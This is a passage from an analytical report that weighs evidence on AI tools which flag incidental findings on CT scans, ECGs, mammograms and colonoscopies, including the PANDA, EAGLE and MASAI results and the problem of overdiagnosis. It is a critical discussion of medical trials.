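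The heart tests are harder to defend. *Coronary Artery Calcification on Non-Cardiac Gated CT Thorax Scans* suggests sending selected patients with moderate or severe incidental calcium for a CT scan of the arteries, in the hope of finding narrowings that surgeons or cardiologists could open. But in the 2020 ISCHEMIA trial of 5,179 people with stable coronary disease, planning an early procedure led to no fewer deaths or heart attacks overall than starting with drugs. A hospital that reports calcium could make a statin discussion the standard response and reserve heart tests for people with symptoms.

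### Pancreatic cancer

Pancreatic cancer, by contrast, is rare and usually fatal. Surgery can cure it only at an early stage, when it seldom causes symptoms and radiologists can barely see the tumour on a CT scan without contrast dye. To train PANDA, another DAMO Academy model, its developers asked radiologists to outline tumours on contrast scans, then transferred the outlines to the same patients' plain scans. This allowed the model to learn from images on which no human could have marked the tumour.

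Chen puts the cancer's rate at about one case in 10,000 people. At 99% specificity, the system would raise about 100 false flags for each cancer present, so the developers aimed for 99.9%.

*Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023) tested the PANDA model on the past scans of 20,530 consecutive patients. In the first 16,420, its specificity for any pancreatic lesion was 99.0%. This rose to 99.5% after the team excluded 80 of the 156 false positives because they pointed to another disease in or near the pancreas. An upgraded version reached 99.9% in the remaining 4,110 patients, with similar exclusions. The exclusions are reasonable for judging the model, but a hospital still has to deal with those patients.

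Cao and colleagues estimate that in the general population about 10% of PANDA's adenocarcinoma flags would be correct, with 11 true and 100 false flags per 100,000 people. Finding one such cancer would therefore take about ten follow-up examinations, which would cost a total of $1,264 to $1,685 in Shanghai. That cost is modest, but these figures don't measure whether finding the cancer helps the patient.

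Across the whole study, PANDA found 31 lesions that doctors had missed at the first visit. Sixteen were cysts and two were adenocarcinomas. One patient had curative surgery as a result, a 57-year-old with a 1.5-centimetre low-grade neuroendocrine tumour. Such tumours often grow so slowly that guidelines allow doctors to monitor them instead of operating, so this patient could have been overdiagnosed.

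A hospital in Ningbo, in eastern China, has used PANDA on patients since November 2024. Wang's New York Times report, *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, gives the early results.

| Ningbo, first 180,000 scans | Number | Per cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | about 1,400 | 58 |
| Patients whom doctors judged to need follow-up | about 300 | 12 or 13 |
| Pancreatic cancers | about 24 | 1 |
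| Early-stage cancers | 14 | |

Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, told Wang that hundreds of people may have faced the terror of a possible cancer diagnosis for nothing. His estimate is about right for the 300 or so people who needed follow-up. The other 1,100 alerts probably frightened nobody, because specialists reviewed the scans before anyone called a patient. This review is the best feature of the Ningbo design, and it requires pancreatic specialists.

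*AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the hospital had analysed more than 240,000 scans and found 84 pancreatic cancers, 43 of them early, and that 38 patients had had surgery intended to cure them. Taken at face value, the first 180,000 scans produced 24 cancers and the last 60,000 produced 60, a sevenfold jump in the detection rate that is hard to believe. More likely, the earlier figure counts only cancers that PANDA helped doctors find, and the later one also includes cancers they would have found anyway. PANDA's added benefit would then be fewer than 84 detections.

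夏 also reports that in a Shanghai trial, 90% of patients in the screened group were alive after one year, against 49% of the comparison group. Lead time could account for much of this difference. REDMOD, a Mayo Clinic model described in International Business Times' *AI Spots Hidden Signs of Pancreatic Cancer Years Before Diagnosis* (2026), found signs of the disease an average of 475 days before diagnosis, longer than the year over which the trial compared survival. The operations in Ningbo are better evidence, since surgery offers the only realistic chance of a cure. But *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from October 2026, found no study in which pancreatic imaging AI had improved stage at diagnosis, the rate of surgery or survival.

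Very early detection can also leave clinicians unsure what to do next. *Routine CT scans show steeper fat loss years before pancreatic cancer diagnosis* (Soundappan, 2026) describes a model that flagged cancers years before diagnosis with two to three times the sensitivity of expert radiologists. A surgeon cannot remove a tumour that nobody can locate, so a patient flagged this early may face repeated scans and a long wait.

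Even when a system finds a cancer early, it can be unclear whether the patient benefited. 陈 describes a 75-year-old woman whose chest CT did not show her tumour. PANDA detected an abnormally wide duct in her pancreas, and doctors then found a 1.8-centimetre mass in which the invasive cancer measured one millimetre. As with the Korean thyroid patients, nobody can tell whether the operation saved her life, though it is more likely in her case because this type of cancer is so aggressive.

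Reporting suspected adenocarcinoma is therefore promising but unproven, while the case for reporting every pancreatic lesion is weak. PANDA distinguishes suspected adenocarcinoma from other lesions, so a hospital can choose which to report.

Adding more cancers increases the workload considerably. Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, has used a system that checks plain CT scans for multiple diseases since May 2026. *一次CT多种疾病同步筛查* (王, 吴 and 张, 2026) reports that by October the system had read 145,900 scans and marked about 3,400 as high risk and 10,500 as medium risk, and doctors had confirmed 130 cancers and other critical illnesses. That is one flag for every ten or eleven scans, whereas PANDA in Ningbo raised an alert on fewer than one scan in 100. The Yuhang system raised more than 100 flags for each confirmed case, though this ratio may improve because some patients were probably still awaiting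 tests.

### Weak heart pumping on the electrocardiogram

The best evidence for opportunistic reading comes from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. AI models can often detect a low ejection fraction from an ECG, although doctors cannot see it there. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. A low value can precede heart failure by years, and an ultrasound of the heart (echocardiogram) measures it without radiation.

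The EAGLE trial randomly assigned 120 US primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, to receive the AI's results or not. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, doctors with a flagged patient got an email suggesting an echocardiogram, and a second email if they neither ordered one nor explained why. Within 90 days, doctors had diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the comparison group, according to *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*.

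The AI led to only a small increase in testing. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* reports that 19.2% of the AI group had an echocardiogram, against 18.2% of the comparison group. Diagnoses rose by half a percentage point, so there were about two extra tests for each extra diagnosis. Among flagged patients, the AI's advice raised the share who had the test from 38% to 50%, yet the share of those tests that found an ejection fraction of 40% or less stayed at about 22%. The additional tests therefore found low ejection fraction about as often as those doctors were already ordering.

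A Taiwanese trial repeated the result in 13,631 hospital patients. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports diagnoses in 1.5% of patients with the AI and 1.1% without it, while about 17% of each group had an echocardiogram. In this trial, the flags mainly led doctors to consult a cardiologist.

Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled these two trials with a smaller one in pregnant and recently pregnant women in Nigeria. They found one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened and no significant rise in echocardiograms. They rate the certainty of the main result as high in the text but low in a table, because the doctors knew which patients had AI results and the three trials defined the outcome differently.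 The low rating seems more accurate. Results from two further trials are not yet available.

The 50% threshold also makes the result look better than it is. Several drugs clearly prolong life in heart failure with an ejection fraction of 40% or less, but the evidence is weaker between 41% and 50%. At the 40% threshold, EAGLE found the condition in 0.9% of the AI group and 0.6% of the comparison group, or roughly one extra case per 300 to 400 people screened. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to show that patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital. Still, an extra diagnosis that takes about two harmless tests and leads to an established treatment is a much better trade-off than most incidental findings offer.

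### Small lung clots and brain aneurysms

Software for emergency departments often looks for blood clots in the lungs and bleeding in the brain. Hospitals may also want to run the same kind of software on routine scans, where it will find smaller clots and unburst aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall).

A large clot in the lung can kill within hours, and doctors agree on how to treat it, but they agree less about how to treat very small ones. In 2011, Wiener, Schwartz and Welch examined American records to see what happened after hospitals adopted a more sensitive CT scan for lung clots. Between 1998 and 2006, diagnoses rose from 62 to 112 per 100,000 people, while deaths fell from 12.3 to 11.9. Even if the new scan caused that entire fall, doctors made about 125 extra diagnoses per death avoided. Blood thinners, the standard treatment, can cause serious bleeding, and presumed complications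 of treatment rose by 2.2 per 100,000, or more than five for each death avoided.

Leaving small clots untreated also carries some risk. Le Gal and colleagues (2022) withheld blood thinners from 266 low-risk patients with clots only in the smallest branches of the lung arteries. About 3% had another clot within 90 days, though none died of one. Because the right response is disputed, an AI system that flags a tiny clot mostly leaves the doctor who receives the alert to decide whether to treat it.

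About 3% of adults have an unruptured brain aneurysm. Finding one is very frightening because a rupture is often fatal. But a Japanese study of 5,720 patients, published in 2012, found that only 0.36% of aneurysms measuring 3 to 4 millimetres burst each year. Repair through a catheter causes complications in about 5% of patients, and open surgery in about 8%. At that rupture rate, it would take about 14 years for the risk avoided by catheter repair to equal the risk of complications. Many patients would have years of repeat scans instead of repair, knowing that the aneurysm might burst. In the same study, more than 4% of aneurysms measuring 10 to 24 millimetres burst each year, so a hospital could reasonably report large aneurysms and leave out the smallest.

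### A test for including a condition

Davenport (2026), in *Why More Medical Testing Doesn’t Always Make Us Healthier*, gives the underlying principle. A test improves health only if it is accurate, if its result changes what someone does, and if that change leads to a better outcome than no test would have. For a committee that is deciding which checks to switch on, this comes down to four questions:

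1. Do doctors know what usually happens to people with this condition if nobody finds it?
2. Does treatment work better when it starts before symptoms?
3. Do the hospital's doctors agree on the next step after a flag?
4. Does the hospital have the staff and equipment to take that step for everyone flagged?

Aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, is a clear case for reporting because it often kills untreated patients within days, surgery or drugs can save them, and a contrast CT confirms or rules it out. 陈 reports that another DAMO Academy model cut the share of dissections missed at the first assessment from 48.8% to 4.8%. The case for reporting the opportunistic targets is more mixed.

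| Target | Course if not found | Benefit of early treatment | Agreed next step | Approximate load per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary calcium | Raised risk of heart attack and death | Good evidence for statins in general | Statin discussion | 5,200 with calcium |
| Pancreatic adenocarcinoma | Usually fatal | Likely, but no trial has shown it | Contrast CT or MRI | 80 alerts and 17 follow-ups for all lesions, at Ningbo's rates |
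| Small pancreatic cyst | Usually harmless | Unclear | Repeat scans, under varying rules | 500 to 2,500 over the age of 40 |
| Ejection fraction of 40% or less | Often progresses to heart failure | Good evidence for drugs | Echocardiogram | 600 flags, at EAGLE's rate |
| Very small lung clot | Uncertain | Uncertain | Disputed | Depends on the scans |
| Brain aneurysm under 5 mm | Rarely bursts | Often outweighed by the risk of repair | Usually repeat scans | 300 with an aneurysm of any size |

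If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the hospital has reason to leave the check off, because better organisation cannot fill gaps in medical knowledge. It can fix problems with the other two before launch. Capacity deserves more attention than it usually gets. Wang reports that even the Ningbo hospital, with its low alert rate, lacked the staff to contact every patient who needed follow-up. An unread cancer warning arguably leaves the patient worse off than if nobody had searched the scan, and the hospital too if the patient later finds out.

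A hospital can disable unwanted checks in the software itself, so that it does not store results it has no plan to act on. Some doctors and patients will object that switching off a check hides information that people have a right to. This objection is much stronger when the software has already produced a finding and the hospital suppresses it than when the hospital never runs the check, since every scan contains things that nobody looks for.

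## Check whether extra detections help patients: breast screening

Breast cancer is a reasonable condition to report because early treatment often works better and hospitals agree on what to do after a suspicious mammogram. The benefit to patients of detecting additional cancers with AI is less certain. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammogram reading with or without AI and followed them for two years. The Lancet published its final results in January 2026.

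### How MASAI used AI

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, and MASAI did the same for its control group. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2025) that in the other group, a commercial AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

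The system also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists read the images before switching on the marks. For the roughly 1% of examinations that the system rated riskiest, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

An interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, covers the first 40,000 women in the AI group. Radiologists found one cancer for every 14 examinations that the AI scored 10, but only one for about every 5,000 that it scored 1 to 7, so a second reader would find very few cancers among the low-scoring examinations.

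*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) adds the two-year follow-up. The table combines its results with the earlier ones.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
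| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29%. They recalled 83 more women, so nearly all the extra recalls were matched by extra cancers. This is far better than moving from setting A to setting B in the earlier example, which added 66 false flags for each additional case. MASAI's results on false positives are very reassuring, but these figures cannot show how many of the 76 extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

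### What the trial proved about interval cancers

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. Radiologists missed some of these cancers when they were visible on the earlier mammogram, while others grew quickly afterward. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls the interval cancer rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality".

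Finding more harmless cancers at screening raises the detection count but does not lower the interval cancer rate, because a cancer that would never cause symptoms will almost never turn up between screenings. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, the rate should fall, because some women who would have noticed a lump a year later will already have had treatment.

In MASAI, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

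The researchers designed MASAI mainly as a non-inferiority trial, to test whether AI-supported reading was acceptably close to the old method. Because AI saves so much reading time, they decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just inside that limit, so AI-supported reading passed. They had also listed superiority as a secondary hypothesis, but the final result did not establish it, because the whole interval would have had to show a reduction. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time.

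Many reports missed this distinction. AusDoc ran the headline *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, and the press release reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) also presented the 12% as an established reduction. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases", which is wrong in the statistical sense. A European expert panel was more careful, calling the reduction nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

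The trial's best single estimate is still a 12% reduction in interval cancers, and a modest fall is more likely than a rise. But these cancers are so rare that, by the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 1.1 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it appears. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of all cancers found at screening or as interval cancers. If the AI had found 76 extra cancers that were all harmless and had prevented no interval cancers, the AI group would have had 338 cancers found at screening and 93 interval cancers, for a sensitivity of 78.4%. About two-thirds of the reported improvement would have appeared without any woman benefiting.

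### Counting every cancer in the trial

A more informative calculation adds the interval cancers to those found at screening. The following sum uses the published counts but was not among the trial's reported analyses.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 | +76 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | −11 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 | +65 |

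The 76 extra detections came with only 11 fewer interval cancers, a ratio of about seven to one. That leaves 65 extra detections that were not offset by a fall in interval cancers. The AI group had 171 more women than the control group, but this accounts for only about one of the 65. The rest are a mixture of lead time, overdiagnosis and chance.

Lead time would produce extra detections in the AI group even if AI caused no overdiagnosis. Suppose a woman has a small tumour in 2022 that would cause no symptoms for three years. With AI, the radiologist finds it in 2022. With standard reading, the radiologist misses it and another finds it at her next routine screen in 2024. The trial's count stops before that screen, so it includes her cancer only if she was in the AI group.

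Chance also affects the size of the excess, because random assignment rarely puts exactly the same number of women with cancer in each group. A rough 95% range for the excess is 10 to 120 cancers, so some excess is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Results from the next screening round would help separate lead time from overdiagnosis. If AI mostly found cancers early, the AI group should have fewer left to find at its next screen, and the two groups' total cancer counts should move closer together. This may take several rounds if the cancers grow slowly. If the extra cancers were mostly harmless, the gap would persist for many years. Other randomised trials could show whether the excess was partly chance, since a random imbalance in one trial is unlikely to recur in another.

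Lång and colleagues point out another reason to wait for later rounds. A more sensitive test finds a backlog of cancers the first time a programme uses it, so the increase in detection may shrink among women who have already had AI-supported screening.

The comparison works only if the control group continues to have standard reading. If both groups get AI at the next round, it will also find harmless cancers among the controls, and the totals will converge even if all 65 extra cancers were overdiagnosed. Keeping the controls on standard reading may be hard, because Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

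Breast cancer mortality would be the most convincing outcome, but the MASAI trial was not designed to measure it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, notes that none of the trial's three reports had mortality or overdiagnosis as an endpoint.

### Which cancers the AI added

The types of cancer partly indicate how much of the excess is harmless. Invasive cancer has spread into the surrounding breast tissue. In-situ cancer is abnormal cells that have not spread, and some never will. Of the 76 extra cancers that radiologists found at screening, 53 were invasive (270 against 217) and 23 were in situ (68 against 45).

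Hernström and colleagues emphasise that AI did not increase the detection of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), the kind most likely to be harmless, with three cases in each group. Of the 21 extra cases of DCIS, 12 were high-grade, which often becomes invasive, and nine were intermediate-grade.

The results for invasive cancers are less reassuring. Grade I tumours, which usually grow slowest, rose from 67 to 100, accounting for 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers. Grade III tumours rose only from 29 to 35. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel took as a sign of "genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". But harmless invasive cancers would usually also be small and confined to the breast, so these features do not distinguish benefit from overdiagnosis.

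Combining the screening results with the interval cancers is more revealing. Pathologists also sort invasive breast cancers into molecular subtypes. Luminal A has the best outlook, and the others, such as triple-negative cancer, are generally more dangerous. The table adds up the published counts. Its count of in-situ interval cancers is the total number of interval cancers minus the invasive ones.

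| AI group against control group | At screening | Interval | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, other than luminal A | 98 v 77 | 43 v 59 | 141 v 136 | +5 |
| All invasive | 270 v 217 | 75 v 89 | 345 v 306 | +39 |
| In situ | 68 v 45 | 7 v 4 | 75 v 49 | +26 |
| Larger than 20 mm | 44 v 48 | 38 v 48 | 82 v 96 | −14 |

Among the more dangerous subtypes, radiologists with AI found 21 more cancers at screening, and 16 fewer appeared afterwards. This is close to one for one, as expected when early detection succeeds. Luminal A cancers, in-situ cancers and a few that pathologists could not classify account for 60 of the 65 excess cancers. The AI group also had fewer large tumours in total.

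This is the trial's strongest evidence that AI helps some women and its best clue to where overdiagnosis may be occurring, but neither is proven. Chance could explain both the drop from 59 to 43 and the difference in large tumours. Slow-growing cancers also have the longest lead times, so an excess of them would appear after two years even if all of them would eventually have caused symptoms.

The mix of extra cancers also changed during the trial. At the interim count, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, compared with 23 of the 76 in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the AI. These subgroups are also small enough for a few dozen cases to change the mix.

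### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM covered more than four times as many women as MASAI but did not assign them randomly. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM's results for 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and at least one of them used AI for 260,739 of the women.

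The AI, made by the company Vara, worked differently from Transpara. It labelled about 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared when a radiologist was about to clear an examination that the AI had classified as highly suspicious. The alert appeared 2,233 times and led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts, which is a good yield for any warning system.

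Comparing the two groups is harder because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and they could already see which examinations it had labelled normal. Some read those with the AI and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues therefore weighted the results to make the groups comparable in which radiologists read the examinations and how the AI had labelled them.

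| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| DCIS, adjusted | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Invasive cancers, adjusted | 5.2 | 4.8 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI and recalls were slightly lower. Before adjustment, recalls were clearly higher with AI, so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the statistical correction. The researchers checked the correction in several ways, and the checks supported it. The finding is still less convincing than MASAI's result, which needed no such correction because a computer had assigned the women at random.

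The extra cancers in PRAIM also raise more concern about overdiagnosis than those in MASAI. More than half were DCIS, compared with less than a third in MASAI. Detection of DCIS rose by 68% and of invasive cancer by 8%, though chance could explain the increase in invasive cancer. The lowest-grade invasive cancers rose by 30%, while the highest-grade fell by 29%.

Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the increase in DCIS could mean more overdiagnosis, but some of these women would otherwise have returned later with invasive cancer. They expected two to three years of follow-up to show how often that would have happened. Until those results are available, PRAIM is good evidence that AI can raise detection in ordinary practice, but it does little to show that patients benefit.

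### The earlier failure of detection software

American hospitals began using software to mark suspicious areas on mammograms long before deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. The Food and Drug Administration approved the first such product in 1998 after promising results on test images. When seven facilities adopted it over the next few years, the share of mammograms that led to a recall rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, rising from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

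The software seems mainly to have drawn attention to calcifications, tiny calcium deposits that are a common sign of DCIS. Lång and colleagues cite a 34% rise in detection of in-situ cancer after the software's introduction, with no matching rise in invasive cancer, though the in-situ rise could have been due to chance. They warn that modern AI might still be too sensitive to calcifications.

A later study of more than 625,000 digital mammograms, read by 271 radiologists, found that computer-aided detection software did not improve accuracy, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* adds that radiologists found more DCIS with the software but no more invasive cancer.

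*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial of the older software, concluded that one reader using it could be an alternative to two readers. The same kind of product may therefore work as a replacement for a second radiologist but do little good when added to a single one. MASAI tested AI as a replacement, so the American experience remains relevant to hospitals that want to add AI to a single radiologist's reading.

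### How researchers estimate breast overdiagnosis

MASAI and PRAIM compare two ways of reading mammograms, so they can show only how much overdiagnosis AI adds. Researchers have argued for decades about how much ordinary mammography causes. Published estimates range from 0 to 54%, according to *Mammographic screening* (Freitas-Junior, Rocha and colleagues, 2025).

The ideal study of overdiagnosis would randomly assign women to screening or to no screening, never screen the second group, and follow everyone until death or for more than two decades. Any lasting excess of cancers in the screened group would be overdiagnosis. According to *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, no trial has both left the second group unscreened and followed women for that long, so most researchers compare cancer rates before and after a country introduces screening. They must make three choices, each of which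 can change the estimate several-fold.

The first is which number of cancers to divide by. Suppose screening causes ten overdiagnoses in a group of women. The overdiagnosis rate is 14% if we divide by the 70 cancers that screening found, 10% if we divide by the 100 cancers the women had during their screening years, including those they noticed themselves, and 5% if we divide by the 200 they had over their whole lives. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* applies several such denominators to a single estimate of 714 overdiagnosed cancers in Norway and gets a different percentage each time.

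Researchers must also decide how much of the excess to attribute to lead time. *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography* found 36.2% more cancers than expected among Italian women aged 50 to 74, five years after screening began. Correcting for lead time reduced the excess to 4.6%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on lead time, which nobody can observe directly in a screened woman.

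Gøtzsche, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) argue in *Estimation of lead time and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* that such corrections remove too much of the overdiagnosis. Suppose that eight out of ten cancers found at screening would have caused symptoms two years later and the other two never would. The true average lead time, based only on the eight, is two years. If a researcher assumes that the other two would have caused symptoms after 12 years, the average doubles to four, and the correction then counts overdiagnosed cancers as early diagnoses.

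They criticised a Swedish analysis that had reduced an excess of 69% to 39%, partly by assuming a lead time of 2.4 years. Duffy, Lynge and Jonsson (2009) answered in *Reply* that they had never presented the 39% as an estimate of overdiagnosis. They also noted that models which allow for cancers that never progress give a similar lead time. That is a good defence of the 2.4 years, but the general problem remains that every such model has to make assumptions about cancers that surgeons have already removed.

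The remaining choice is how many cancers to assume there would have been without screening. Some of the highest American estimates come from Archie Bleyer and Gilbert Welch, who in 2012 estimated that 70,000 breast cancers were overdiagnosed in the United States in 2008. The Harvard radiologist Kopans, in *Kopans: New NEJM paper offers rehash on 'overdiagnosis'*, objects that they took their baseline from 1976 to 1978, just after a brief burst of screening had removed some cancers early. They assumed that the underlying rate then grew by 0.25% a year, but Kopans points to Connecticut records in which invasive breast cancer had risen by 1% a year since 1940.

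Growth of 0.25% a year from 1977 to 2008 raises the expected rate by 8%, while growth of 1% a year raises it by 36%. Using the higher figure, Kopans finds no overdiagnosis of invasive cancer. The criticism of the baseline is serious and shows that the highest estimates depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. But the 1% figure is also a guess, because it assumes that a trend which began in 1940 would have continued unchanged until 2008.

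Kopans's other main argument is weaker. He says that nobody has seen an invasive cancer found by mammography disappear on its own, but a cancer can be overdiagnosed without disappearing if it grows too slowly to cause harm.

Randomised trials do not require a guess about the baseline. Freitas-Junior and colleagues report that trial estimates of overdiagnosis range from 11% to 22%. AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening* reports that a British review panel put the figure at 19% of the cancers diagnosed in women invited for screening. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports a lower estimate, from a study of more than 57,000 women in the English programme, of 3.7% of cancers found at screening. Freitas-Junior and colleagues also cite an American estimate of about one in seven. Because the trials have the better design,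 a figure between 10% and 20% seems more plausible than either extreme.

If the extra cancers in MASAI were no different from those that mammography already finds, about 3 of the 76 would be overdiagnosed by the English estimate and about 11 by the American one. The true number could well be higher, because cancers that two radiologists would have missed are probably less dangerous on average, and because Transpara, like most cancer models, was trained on biopsy results.

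### What may not carry over from Sweden

AI saved time in MASAI mostly because a second radiologist no longer read about nine in ten examinations. American hospitals usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reading to drop. Amy Patel, one of the three American radiologists Hall interviewed, called for similar studies with single readers.

Sweden also recalls very few women. The recall rate was about 2% in MASAI, about 4% in PRAIM, and 10% at the seven American facilities before they adopted the older software. Radiologists who recall one woman in ten may respond to an AI mark differently from those who recall one in fifty. Swedish readers can also refer a doubtful case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together. The AI group had 2,023 such meetings and 1,110 recalls, so this step probably filtered out many false alarms. A hospital without these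 meetings could see more recalls from the same software. If it mainly wants to recall fewer women, it would have to test the AI at a threshold chosen for that purpose.

The 16 radiologists were mostly experienced, and 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year. They worked with one make of mammography machine and one version of one AI system. The Swedish radiologists dismissed most of the AI's strongest warnings, which less experienced readers might find harder to do.

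Risk scores may change in a new setting. Transpara's developers intended about 10% of examinations to score 10, but in MASAI only 7.2% did. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study of Google's mammography AI, found that images from live use at 12 sites differed enough from earlier data that the threshold needed recalibration. In a programme that copies MASAI, a similar shift would change how many examinations get a second reader, so staff should check the score distribution in a silent trial before they remove any readings.

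## Check whether extra detections help patients: colonoscopy

Unlike mammography, which finds cancers that already exist, colonoscopy can also prevent cancer, because a doctor can remove the growths from which most bowel cancers develop. Software that finds more of these growths could therefore reduce the number of cancers, whereas in MASAI the AI group had more cancers detected. Dozens of randomised trials show that the software finds more growths, but none has measured whether patients then get fewer cancers, so the guidelines rely on a computer model to estimate that effect.

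### How the software marks polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube out. CADe marks anything on the live video that looks like a polyp, a small growth on the lining. The system tested in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) sounds an alert and draws a blue box around the suspected polyp on a second monitor. The doctor looks again and decides whether to remove it. Some marks fall on folds or bubbles, but a doctor can usually dismiss these within seconds. Real polyps that would never have caused harm are a more serious problem.

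An adenoma is a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. Fewer than 5% ever do, and the change probably takes at least ten years on average, according to Maida, Dahiya and colleagues (2024), in *Screening and Surveillance of Colorectal Cancer*. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), NICE, which advises England's health service, cites an expert's estimate that less than 0.1% of polyps under 5 millimetres become cancer. Doctors call an adenoma advanced if it measures at least 10 millimetres or has certain worrying features under the microscope.

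Doctors miss many adenomas during colonoscopy. Researchers measure the miss rate by giving the same patient two colonoscopies in a row and counting the adenomas found only in the second. In six such studies, the first examination missed 35% of adenomas without CADe and 16% with it, as Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues report in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (2025), the position statement of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. Large growths are hard to overlook, so most missed adenomas are small or flat, and the extra ones found with CADe are mostly small.

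### What the trials found

The best summary of the evidence is a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. The table gives its main results as Bretthauer and colleagues report them.

| | Without CADe | With CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Patients with at least one advanced lesion | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Patients with at least one harmless polyp | 28.8% | 34.0% |
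| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Withdrawal time | 9.7 minutes | 10.3 minutes |

The adenoma detection rate, the share of patients found to have an adenoma, rose by 8 percentage points. In the *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan and colleagues, 2025), the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) puts the rise in advanced lesions at 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 4. The table shows a rise of 1.2 points. The AGA seems to have applied the trials' pooled relative increase of 16% to the starting rate of 11.5%, which gives 1.8 points.

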